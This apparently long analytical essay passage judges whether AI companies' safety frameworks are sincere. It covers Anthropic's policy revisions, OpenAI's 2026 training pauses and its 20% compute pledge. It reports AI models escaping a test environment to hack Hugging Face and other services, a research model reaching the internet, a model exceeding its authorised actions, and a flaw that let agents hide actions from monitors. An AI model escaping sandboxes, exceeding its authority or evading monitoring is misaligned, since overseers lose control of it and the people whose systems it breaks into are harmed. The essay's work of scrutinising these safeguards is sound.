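There is weaker evidence that the dispute influenced the rewrite. Mowshowitz reports having confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently", so the dispute could have affected the final decision or the date. In its announcement, Anthropic gives an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one of its reasons for the rewrite, and the confrontation was part of that climate. A long drafting process shows that the idea came before the dispute, but not why the board acted that month. Minutes of the board meeting, or a publication date set before the dispute began, would be better evidence.

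### Amodei's call for a slowdown

In September 2026, seven months after the change, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. This fits Karnofsky's defence, which centred on his objection to Anthropic slowing down alone. Karnofsky wrote that he wouldn't want the company to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like an alternative. He also argued that the leader in a race can most credibly propose stopping it, since nobody can accuse the leader of wanting to stop because it is losing. On that argument, Anthropic had to stay near the front for Amodei's call to be credible.

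Other parts of the defence fit less well with Amodei's September call. In February, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem or see better coordination as a key goal of these policies, though he acknowledged that this could change. A reader, I.M.J. McInnis, objected at the time that people can create political will, and that Amodei could help by saying publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. Williams and Freund argued more mildly that a company which blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei's call is roughly what they were asking for. If it was worth making in September, Anthropic needs to explain why it removed its own commitment in February without making the call then. It might answer that the risks or the politics had changed since. That would support Karnofsky's view that companies can't foresee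 what they will need to do, but it would also mean that Anthropic gave up on the political environment a few months too early.

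## Publication dates, summits, laws and fundraising

Anthropic's rewrite during the Pentagon dispute is one of many safety documents published or revised at suspicious times. When a company publishes a framework days before a summit, or edits one days before a launch, critics conclude that it was trying to impress an audience or avoid its own rule. Loosening a rule just before it would apply can be much stronger evidence of insincerity than publishing before a summit.

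The table lists the main frameworks and revisions alongside events from around the same time. Governments held a series of AI summits in Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 are the rules that now build on companies' frameworks. Most of the document dates come from Anthropic's version history and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

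| Date | Document | Nearby events |
|---|---|---|
| 19 Sep 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic (25 Sep); Bletchley summit (1–2 Nov) |
| 18 Dec 2023 | OpenAI, beta version | Bletchley summit, six weeks earlier |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind, first version | Seoul summit (21–22 May) |
| 15 Oct 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion (2 Oct) |
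| Early Feb 2025 | Meta, first version; Google DeepMind, version 2.0; xAI, draft | Seoul deadline and Paris summit (10 Feb) |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | OpenAI announces a $40 billion round (31 Mar) |
| 15 Apr 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | OpenAI's round, two weeks earlier |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 (22 May) |
| 14 Jul 2025 | Meta, version 1.1 | EU publishes its code of practice (10 Jul) |
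| 20 Aug 2025 | xAI, final version | EU duties for general-purpose models begin (2 Aug) |
| 22 Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | California enacts SB 53 (29 Sep) |
| 30 Dec 2025 | xAI, revised version | SB 53 takes effect (1 Jan); xAI raises $20 billion (6 Jan) |
| 24 Feb 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Anthropic raises $30 billion (12 Feb); Pentagon dispute |
| 2 Apr 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.1 | Readers point out unclear wording in version 3.0 |
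| 18 Aug 2026 | OpenAI announces a revision | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July) |

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 pledged to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit. That gave them until 10 February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

According to an early-2025 copy of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, ten of the sixteen published a framework in time: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, though xAI had only a draft. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had published none.

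The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, used a stricter test and found that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta was one of the ten, although it had published a framework. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Six companies met the deadline if one counts only full compliance, nine if one counts finished frameworks, and ten if one also counts xAI's draft.

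Of the four companies that signed later, Magic and NVIDIA published frameworks, while 01.AI and Minimax did not. More than a year after the deadline, Stelling and colleagues still listed six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Minimax and four original signatories.

xAI's case is the most instructive. Its eight-page draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI gave itself until 10 May 2025 to finish it and missed that date too, as Çelebi reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025). In July it released its Grok 4 model without any safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI (2025) finally published a full framework on 20 August, more than six months after the Seoul deadline.

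The delay matters less than the changes to the draft's thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that the February draft contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them, and that xAI left them out of the final version. Model Republic points out that the August version did include a clear risk threshold, though xAI introduced its thresholds as ones it "may utilize". The draft's numbers may have been only placeholders, but a reader who took them seriously in February would have expected Grok 4 to trigger some response in July.

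The companies that ignored the deadline appear to have faced very few consequences. This makes publication slightly more informative than if every company had complied, since a company evidently could stay silent. It also shows how little a company had to do to look compliant. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from when the companies signed, complained that people mostly noticed which companies had such documents and almost entirely ignored what the documents said or whether companies followed them.

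### The security change before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to protect against. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and turned on its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

ASL-3 security is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. Before 14 May, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. A footnote defines sophistication based on access alone, so the term covers anyone who has access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covers employees without such access, who would find the weights hardest to steal.

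Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. A model that can help novices make weapons is most dangerous when large numbers of people can use it without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works reliably, than through theft, and that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing the weights. ASL-3 security was also meant for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job. With such a model, Anthropic worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal them.

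Critics replied that outsiders didn't know how many employees had this kind of access. If everyone who works directly with the weights had it, Anthropic might have excluded much of its technical staff. Both arguments depend heavily on this number, which the changelog doesn't give.

The critics also argued that criminal hackers, though still covered, often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its engineers from taking the weights may not stop a criminal with an engineer's password. They added that thieves might want a valuable model for reasons unrelated to weapons, and their copy could then spread. They also objected that ASL-3 security had to be good enough until a model reached the *next* threshold, by which point the model might be speeding up AI research considerably and be well worth stealing.

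The most serious suspicion was that Anthropic had been breaking its own policy. If its protections met the old standard, it is hard to see why it needed to change the standard a week before the launch. The critics accepted that there were possible innocent explanations, such as Anthropic having met the old standard for a short time with measures that were too burdensome to keep up. The policy allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, to approve similar interim measures, such as storing the weights on an isolated network, as long as these gave the same level of assurance and they shared the plan with the board. So Anthropic may have had a way to release the model on time without changing the standard.

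What Anthropic published at the launch of Opus 4 gives evidence for both views. According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic launched the model while still improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats". But it had already put in place more than 100 security controls, including a requirement for two people to authorise access to the weights, which makes theft by a lone employee harder. It also applied ASL-3 as a precaution, without having established that Opus 4 needed it, which a company that only wanted to escape its own rules would be unlikely to do.

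The journalist Garrison Lovely made a different charge on the day of the release, in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and Lovely wrote that it had released an ASL-3 model without doing so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and the company later pointed out that the current one defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against those thresholds. One critic who had repeated the charge withdrew it and apologised.

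Lovely still had a point, because the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the new policy didn't contain. Anthropic had also put off describing the ASL-4 safeguards until a future update. It had dropped the original promise on 31 March, 52 days before the release, explaining in the changelog that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on its website mentioned only the new commitment, so "quietly" seems fair, although anyone could read about the change in the policy itself.

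The change to insider security is harder to defend than the change to the ASL-4 promise, because Anthropic partly replaced that promise but put nothing in place of the protection against insiders.

### What a date can show

A deadline can explain when a company published without explaining what it wrote. The Seoul signatories all faced the same deadline, yet Stelling and colleagues gave their frameworks very different scores. The three companies that had a framework before the Seoul summit (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) average 29%, and the nine that published their first one afterwards average 16%. The first three may have scored higher because nobody was making them write a framework, but they are also leading developers, with more staff for such work and more time to revise. G42, which published for the deadline with help from SaferAI, scored higher than Google DeepMind.

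Documents with no obvious outside prompt make a better comparison group. The clearest examples are versions 2.0 and 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, neither of which came out near a summit or new law. OpenAI's 2023 beta Preparedness Framework probably belongs with them, because it came out six weeks after the Bletchley summit. If companies wrote for show only when they faced an outside deadline, these documents should contain the firmest commitments.

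The tiny sample of safety policies released around summits, laws and fundraising gives no support to the idea that an audience makes the text worse. In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research and new reports on capabilities and safeguards. It also widened its escape clause, doubled the maximum time between tests from three months to six, and dropped a rule that its tests should leave a fixed margin before a dangerous threshold. Version 2.1 added a threshold for weapons and dropped the promise about the ASL-4 safety level. OpenAI's 2025 revision was similarly mixed.

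Coincidences are also common, because so much happens in this industry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twelve events a year could look like a motive for publishing, and that a critic counts any event within two weeks before or after publication. A company that picked its publication date at random would have about a 63% chance of landing near at least one of them. If the critic names a single event beforehand and allows three days on either side, the chance falls to about 2%.

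Anthropic published version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the same day that OpenAI announced its $40 billion round, and there is no reason to think the two are connected. Meta revised its framework four days after the EU published its code of practice, and four days later it announced that it wouldn't sign the code. The timing of the revision alone looks like preparation to sign.

The best evidence of what prompted a safety document is usually in its text. xAI (2025) updated its framework two days before California's law took effect and stated that it complied with the law. It changed the title from Risk Management Framework to Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and added "catastrophic risks" to its description of what the policy covers. The law uses the terms "frontier AI framework" and "catastrophic risk" and specifies what a framework has to contain, so it probably influenced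 the wording as well as the date. xAI did not change its opening sentence about how seriously it considers safety.

Coincidence is a much less convincing explanation for Anthropic's change in May 2025. The policy was twenty months old, and Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the week before it first applied to a released model. The two remaining explanations are that Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard, or that its staff read the footnote closely for the first time because they were about to apply it, and decided that it demanded more than the risk justified. Either would have led to a change at about that time, so the date alone doesn't show which is correct.

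Other dates could help distinguish between the two explanations, such as when Anthropic decided that Opus 4 would need ASL-3, when somebody first drafted the new footnote, and when the company last checked its security against the old one. A draft from January would support the second explanation, while one written the day after a failed security review would support the first. These records probably exist, since the board has to approve every change to the policy.

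Anthropic's earlier conduct counts slightly in its favour. When it extended the testing interval in October 2024, it admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days after the old limit. It said the short interval had pushed teams to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones. Then too, it was loosening a rule it had found hard to keep, but it disclosed the breach itself. In May 2025, when much more was at stake, it reported no breach. Either there wasn't one, or Anthropic was less forthcoming than it had been in October.

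Still, the May change is better evidence for the hedged-statement reading than any publication date in the table. It suggests that when a specific requirement conflicted with a launch date, or was about to, the requirement was easier to change.

### Money

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy is direct evidence that companies write these documents partly for governments. Anthropic wrote in it that the policy "helps satisfy" the commitments it made to the White House and at the Seoul summit, and that the policy might inform regulators. It also described the policy as an internal operating procedure, a way of informing the public and a prototype for other companies, but didn't mention investors.

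The link to fundraising is mostly conjecture. Anthropic published its first policy six days before Amazon announced its investment, which could suggest that the promise to pause helped attract the money. Anthropic removed that promise twelve days after raising $30 billion, which could suggest that investors wanted it gone or that the company no longer needed it. Fundraising could explain both adding the promise and removing it, so it doesn't explain much. Large investments also take a long time to negotiate, so a policy's publication date is a poor guide to what investors knew or asked for.

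A company could adopt a safety policy to protect itself from its investors, because a public commitment makes it harder for them to push for less spending on safety. The dates would look the same as if the company had adopted the policy to attract investors.

The closest documented link between safety and fundraising involves xAI, and its critics made it. WIRED reported that several nonprofits wrote a letter while SpaceX, which had bought xAI, was preparing its stock-market prospectus. The letter argued that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors saw the combined company. Two former OpenAI employees founded one of the groups, Guidelight AI Standards. The letter shows that critics think investors should care about safety, but not that investors do care or that xAI had them in mind when it wrote its framework. A pitch document that cited a safety framework would be real evidence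 of a link, as would an investor's account of asking for one before investing.

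## What companies did when their commitments became costly

The date of a safety document may suggest why a company wrote it. The company's sincerity is easier to judge once keeping a commitment would delay a product, take up engineers' time or annoy customers. Few commitments have reached that point, because many require things companies would do anyway, and the most demanding ones apply to models that nobody had built until 2025 or 2026.

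### Promises to the White House

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple made the same ones in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to red-team their models, protect the weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish reports on what their models can and can't do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored how well all sixteen had kept these promises by the end of 2024.

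The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the original text. Protecting model weights, for example, became three indicators: storing the weights securely, running a programme to detect insider threats, and giving access only to staff whose jobs require it. A company got a point if its own public documents gave enough evidence that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately made all 480 judgements and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The team blamed many of the disagreements on the commitments' ambiguous wording.

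The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). The other ten companies averaged 41%. Apple, which had had the least time, came last with 13%. Scores also varied a lot between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated images and sound | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
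| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir's score. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero on protecting model weights, which gives an average of 17%. The detailed scores give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%, but protecting weights ranks last with either figure.

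Some of these results fit the suspicion that companies keep the promises that suit them. All sixteen described their models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. The 92% score for labelling is inflated because companies whose models don't produce images or sound automatically got full marks. The eight companies whose models do averaged 84%.

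A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only the reporting commitment required companies to publish anything. Companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their model weights, and some of the sixteen barely develop models at all.

The scoring could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies disclosed, so a company could earn a point for a programme that no outsider has seen. They also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it has partnerships with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The researchers rejected some claims, including one from Salesforce, which cited its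 rewards for reporting security flaws but never said that they covered its AI systems.

The scores are even weaker evidence of whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies earned many of their points for things they would have done without signing.

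### Rules that don't apply yet

A similar problem affects safety frameworks, because their stricter rules apply only once models become capable enough. For twenty months after Anthropic adopted its policy, it released every model under the baseline ASL-2 standard, which covers training models to refuse dangerous requests and defending the weights against opportunistic thieves. During that time, it could comply with the stricter rules for releasing an ASL-3 model without doing anything. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. Its rule against releasing dangerous models therefore didn't yet require it to withhold any of them.

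Keeping a safety commitment is stronger evidence of a company's sincerity when the commitment conflicts with its business interests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincere company follows a rule 99% of the time when doing so has no downside, and an insincere one follows it 97% of the time. Ten compliant releases in a row, counted as independent, would raise a reader's odds that the company is sincere by less than a quarter. Now suppose the rule would delay a product by three months, and that a sincere company would follow it 70% of the time and an insincere one 20%. Seeing the company follow it once would multiply the reader's odds by 3.5.

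Preparing for a threshold is better evidence that a commitment is a plan than staying below the threshold is, because preparing takes work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began implementing the ASL-3 standard although Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its most recent model at the time, didn't need it. A company that planned to drop the rule once it applied would have had little reason to do this.

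### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic turned on the safeguards in its higher safety standard for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, but its policy required them. Under the policy, Anthropic had to apply the higher standard to any model unless it had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and its tests had not settled whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than Claude Sonnet 4, which came out at the same time under the weaker ASL-2 standard. This is what we would expect if the company were applying a test to each model. It could have applied the strict safeguards to both if it wanted only publicity, and it would probably have found a reason to exempt both if it wanted only to avoid the trouble.

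Making Claude resistant to jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons took considerable work, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by Holden Karnofsky, who advised on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time. Researchers developed new classifiers, which Karnofsky says they prioritized largely because of the policy. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide which customers could have exemptions. Partners who offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same protections. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people from many departments to coordinate the work.

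Karnofsky doubts that all this would have happened without something like the policy. His is the most detailed published account of a safety framework forcing a company to act. It largely rules out customers as the cause, since they were pushing for exemptions, and it doesn't attribute the work to an incident or a government. But Karnofsky helped design the policy, and nobody outside Anthropic can check his judgment of what would have happened without it. He also gives no figures for what the work cost and doesn't mention any release that it delayed.

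He also reports a smaller effect that is easier to believe because it is mundane. Anthropic published a report explaining why its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. Since then, when staff have considered loosening the classifiers or granting an exemption, people have often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The public report has made some later choices harder, which is one thing a plan is supposed to do.

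Oliver Habryka, replying to Karnofsky, doubted that the safeguards achieve much. He believed that about ten hours of effort was enough to jailbreak basically any model, which would barely slow someone serious about building a biological weapon. He added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the subject and might be wrong. Even if he is right, the policy did lead Anthropic to build the safeguards.

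The effect on security was more mixed. Karnofsky says the policy led to a concerted effort across the company, much of it on a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave Anthropic's network. Model weights are very large files, so these limits make them slow to steal. He thinks the limits were a reasonable bet and that Anthropic gained from building up its security staff and skills. But he worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of threats.

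Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 security had to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. Karnofsky considers that unrealistic in the time available. He believes Anthropic probably met the lower standard, which didn't cover such employees, even without the limits on outgoing data. If so, Anthropic's most ambitious security work went beyond what the easier reading of its policy required. That reflects well on the staff, but it also means the requirement, on that reading, wasn't very demanding. Anthropic had adopted wording close to the easier reading eight days before the release.

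Karnofsky noticed that the urgency disappeared once Anthropic reached ASL-3, because the next goals were "daunting and abstract". Before those goals came due, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, so no one found out whether it would have kept the most demanding part of the policy.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had trouble with a commitment that was much easier to keep. In late March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the short report on a model's abilities and safety that usually comes with a release. Under the White House commitments, such reports "should include the safety evaluations conducted". Google had also signed the Seoul commitments on transparency.

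Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that Google regarded the release as experimental. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the model card when the model became generally available. Google published a card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release and before general availability. Critics complained that it included very little about the safety tests.

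Google's reply is consistent with the White House commitments, which set no deadline for publishing a report. A company could also reasonably run a trial with a few users before finishing the paperwork. But this model was already available to the public, and its risks don't depend on whether Google calls it experimental. If a company can postpone its duty to report by using that label, it can decide for itself when the duty begins.

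Publishing on time would have required some staff time or a slightly later launch, so the delay is a poor test of how Google would treat a more demanding commitment. It does suggest that reporting mattered less to Google than speed. Google may have been working on the April card all along, or the criticism may have led it to publish sooner. Internal drafts from before the criticism would support the first explanation.

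The episode also shows a gap in the White House study. Google scored 86% for public reporting, based on evidence from before this release. Each indicator covers whether adequate evidence exists but not when the company published it, so a company that always reported three weeks late could get full marks.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is a harder test, because it stopped work on its most valuable models several times.

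| What OpenAI stopped | Apparent trigger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in its research clusters with code execution or tools that could reach the internet | Hugging Face break-in in July | Work resumed case by case under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Hugging Face break-in | Resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Restarted on 28 August |
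| Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules | Finding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical | Much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| Training its most capable models | A research model reached the internet in September | Resumed on 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | OpenAI cited it in November as a model it had held back |

In the July incident, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, which OpenAI didn't name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount.

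The Preparedness Framework didn't require most of this. If OpenAI finds that its safeguards aren't working as expected, the framework commits it to validating the information and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient, but doesn't mention pausing training after an incident. OpenAI described its new approach as extending beyond the framework, so little of the credit for the two-week pause should go to the framework.

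OpenAI warned of this kind of accident in its April 2025 framework. It wrote that a model that was good at hacking and could act for long periods without direction might bypass sandboxes and monitoring, and that OpenAI could then lose track of all its other risks. It required safeguards against misalignment before any "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of hacking ability, and it is debatable whether a test counts as a deployment. OpenAI has since said that its monitoring before the incident concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it had considered the riskiest work, and didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI had described the danger fifteen months before the accident but closed this gap in its monitoring only afterward.

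The framework had a clearer effect on Astra. After the break-in, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as its existing GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, the day it concluded that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to all work on the model. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had other reasons to be careful with Astra, but it tied these extra steps to the framework's threshold.

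### Whether OpenAI followed its rule for Critical models

The framework's rule for a model at the Critical level is stricter than slowing down. For hacking, OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified standards for safeguards and security at that level. Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI hadn't yet specified its responses to Critical models. OpenAI said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical.

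OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company was still updating the framework when it declared Astra Critical, and that it released the model two days later. OpenAI had expected the update but not promised it, so the delay didn't breach the framework. But the update might have given outsiders a Critical standard to compare with what OpenAI did.

It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the rule about halting. On 7 August, it paused only the Astra work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. In its defence, it hadn't yet found that Astra was Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI must start working on safeguards when a model only appears likely to cross a threshold, and it did so. By the time it made the formal finding, it had defined new requirements for isolation and monitoring. The framework requires OpenAI to specify the standards for a Critical model but not to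 publish them, so OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt never took effect.

That argument makes a breach hard to prove, but it also shows how little the rule restricted OpenAI. The rule required a halt until OpenAI had a standard, so its strictness depended on that standard, which OpenAI wrote while it was developing the model and then decided it had met.

OpenAI did publish some of its evidence. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak attempts meant to get its help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a simulation of the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, with tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after these targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

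These are large improvements, but readers can't tell from either result whether Astra passed. Under the framework, OpenAI identifies a threshold of effectiveness for each safeguard, but it didn't say in its announcement what the threshold was for refusing jailbreaks or when it was chosen. A result of 91.5% is a pass if OpenAI decided in July that 90% was enough, but a threshold chosen after seeing the result would only describe how the model performed.

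To comply, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks and restricted its launch. That is a substantial setback for a company in a race, though much smaller than a halt of unknown length would have been.

### A withheld release

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, barred training runs from the internet, and resumed training on 1 October. This pause also followed an incident, and it lasted less than a month.

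OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before the model had hurt anyone. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI named it as an example of holding back a model "when we need more time to meet our safety standards".

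On 1 September, OpenAI highlighted staying within authorised limits as a strength of the original Astra. OpenAI's next model did badly at this, and the company withheld it. A company that cared only about appearances would have been tempted to release the model and emphasise a different result.

A company acting sensibly in its own interest might also have withheld the model. OpenAI had just had two embarrassing escapes, and a released model that exceeded its authority in customers' systems could have been a commercial disaster. OpenAI also already had a strong model on sale, so it gave up less by withholding a successor than it would have by withholding its only flagship. The written standards probably mattered too, but OpenAI had tightened them after the Hugging Face incident, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of the incident. Withholding a release in a year without such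 incidents, with a rival about to launch, would be stronger evidence that the standards affected the decision.

### Why companies' own reports aren't enough

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the companies, which have an obvious interest in looking careful. Even an honest company can be wrong about its own compliance. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had put in place "universal monitoring" for risky actions wherever Astra acted as an agent. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, reported on a pilot review, done earlier in the year, of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

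The review may have covered an earlier version of the system, so it doesn't necessarily contradict what OpenAI said in August. But OpenAI's staff could have truthfully reported that every agent had a monitor without knowing that the agents could evade it. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the organisations said they hadn't verified the fixes.

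OpenAI also claims, based on its own retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the main failure was running the models without those safeguards during testing. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this finding, but an outsider could check it by repeating the retrospective tests.

Companies also choose which decisions to report. OpenAI can publish a post when it pauses a training run, but it probably wouldn't publish one if its leadership refused a pause that staff had recommended. If, for example, staff recommended ten pauses in a year and leadership agreed to four, outsiders would hear only about those four and might conclude that the company always stops when it should. An evaluator who could read the Safety Advisory Group's records could also count the six refusals.

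## Whether the documents bind leaders or speak for safety teams

If OpenAI's leaders did refuse most of the pauses that staff recommended, the staff could still have written most of the company's safety framework and meant it, while the leaders never intended to be bound by it. Calling the framework sincere or insincere would then be too simple, because its writers and the leaders with the power to act on it had different intentions.

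### What it takes for a company to intend something

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation can have intentions of its own because it has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart that sets out roles and ranks, and rules for recognising which decisions count as the company's. If a vice-president signs a contract by the usual procedure, the company has decided to sign it, even if she privately thinks it is a bad deal. But an engineer's promise of the same thing in a memo is not a company decision, even if the engineer is sincere.

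Bratman extended his account of planning to small groups. Two people share an intention to paint a house, for example, if each intends that they paint it together, they are willing to fit their plans to each other's, and both know all this. The members of a safety team can likewise share an intention that the company test its next model for ten weeks. But they can't carry this out alone if somebody else sets the release date, so the company may have no such plan.

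A company can also be committed to something that most of its leaders think is unnecessary. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied how this happens when a group votes on connected questions. Suppose a company's policy requires stricter safeguards if a model is dangerous and users can get around the existing protections. Three executives disagree:

| | Is the model dangerous? | Can users get around the protections? | Do we need stricter safeguards? |
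|---|---|---|---|
| First executive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second executive | Yes | No | No |
| Third executive | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If leaders vote on the first two questions and then apply the policy, the company has to add the safeguards, but it doesn't if they vote directly on the third question. A framework with real authority requires them to settle what the model can do and how well the protections work, and then accept the result. If the framework leaves the final decision to their judgement, they can skip to the third question.

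### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The pledge came from senior staff. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, was a co-founder of the company, its chief scientist and a board member.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to 20%. The team got its computing power from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but leaders routinely turned them down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's requests for comment.

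One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. If OpenAI's computing power in July 2023 came to 100 units a year, the team could have expected about 17 units in its first ten months under the first interpretation, about 4 under the second, and as little as 1 under the third.

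Under the third interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team almost no computing power and still been on schedule. That defence became much weaker in May 2024, when OpenAI dissolved the team about three years before most of it would have been due. OpenAI could have said that other teams would use the rest for similar research, but it would have had to explain its promise differently.

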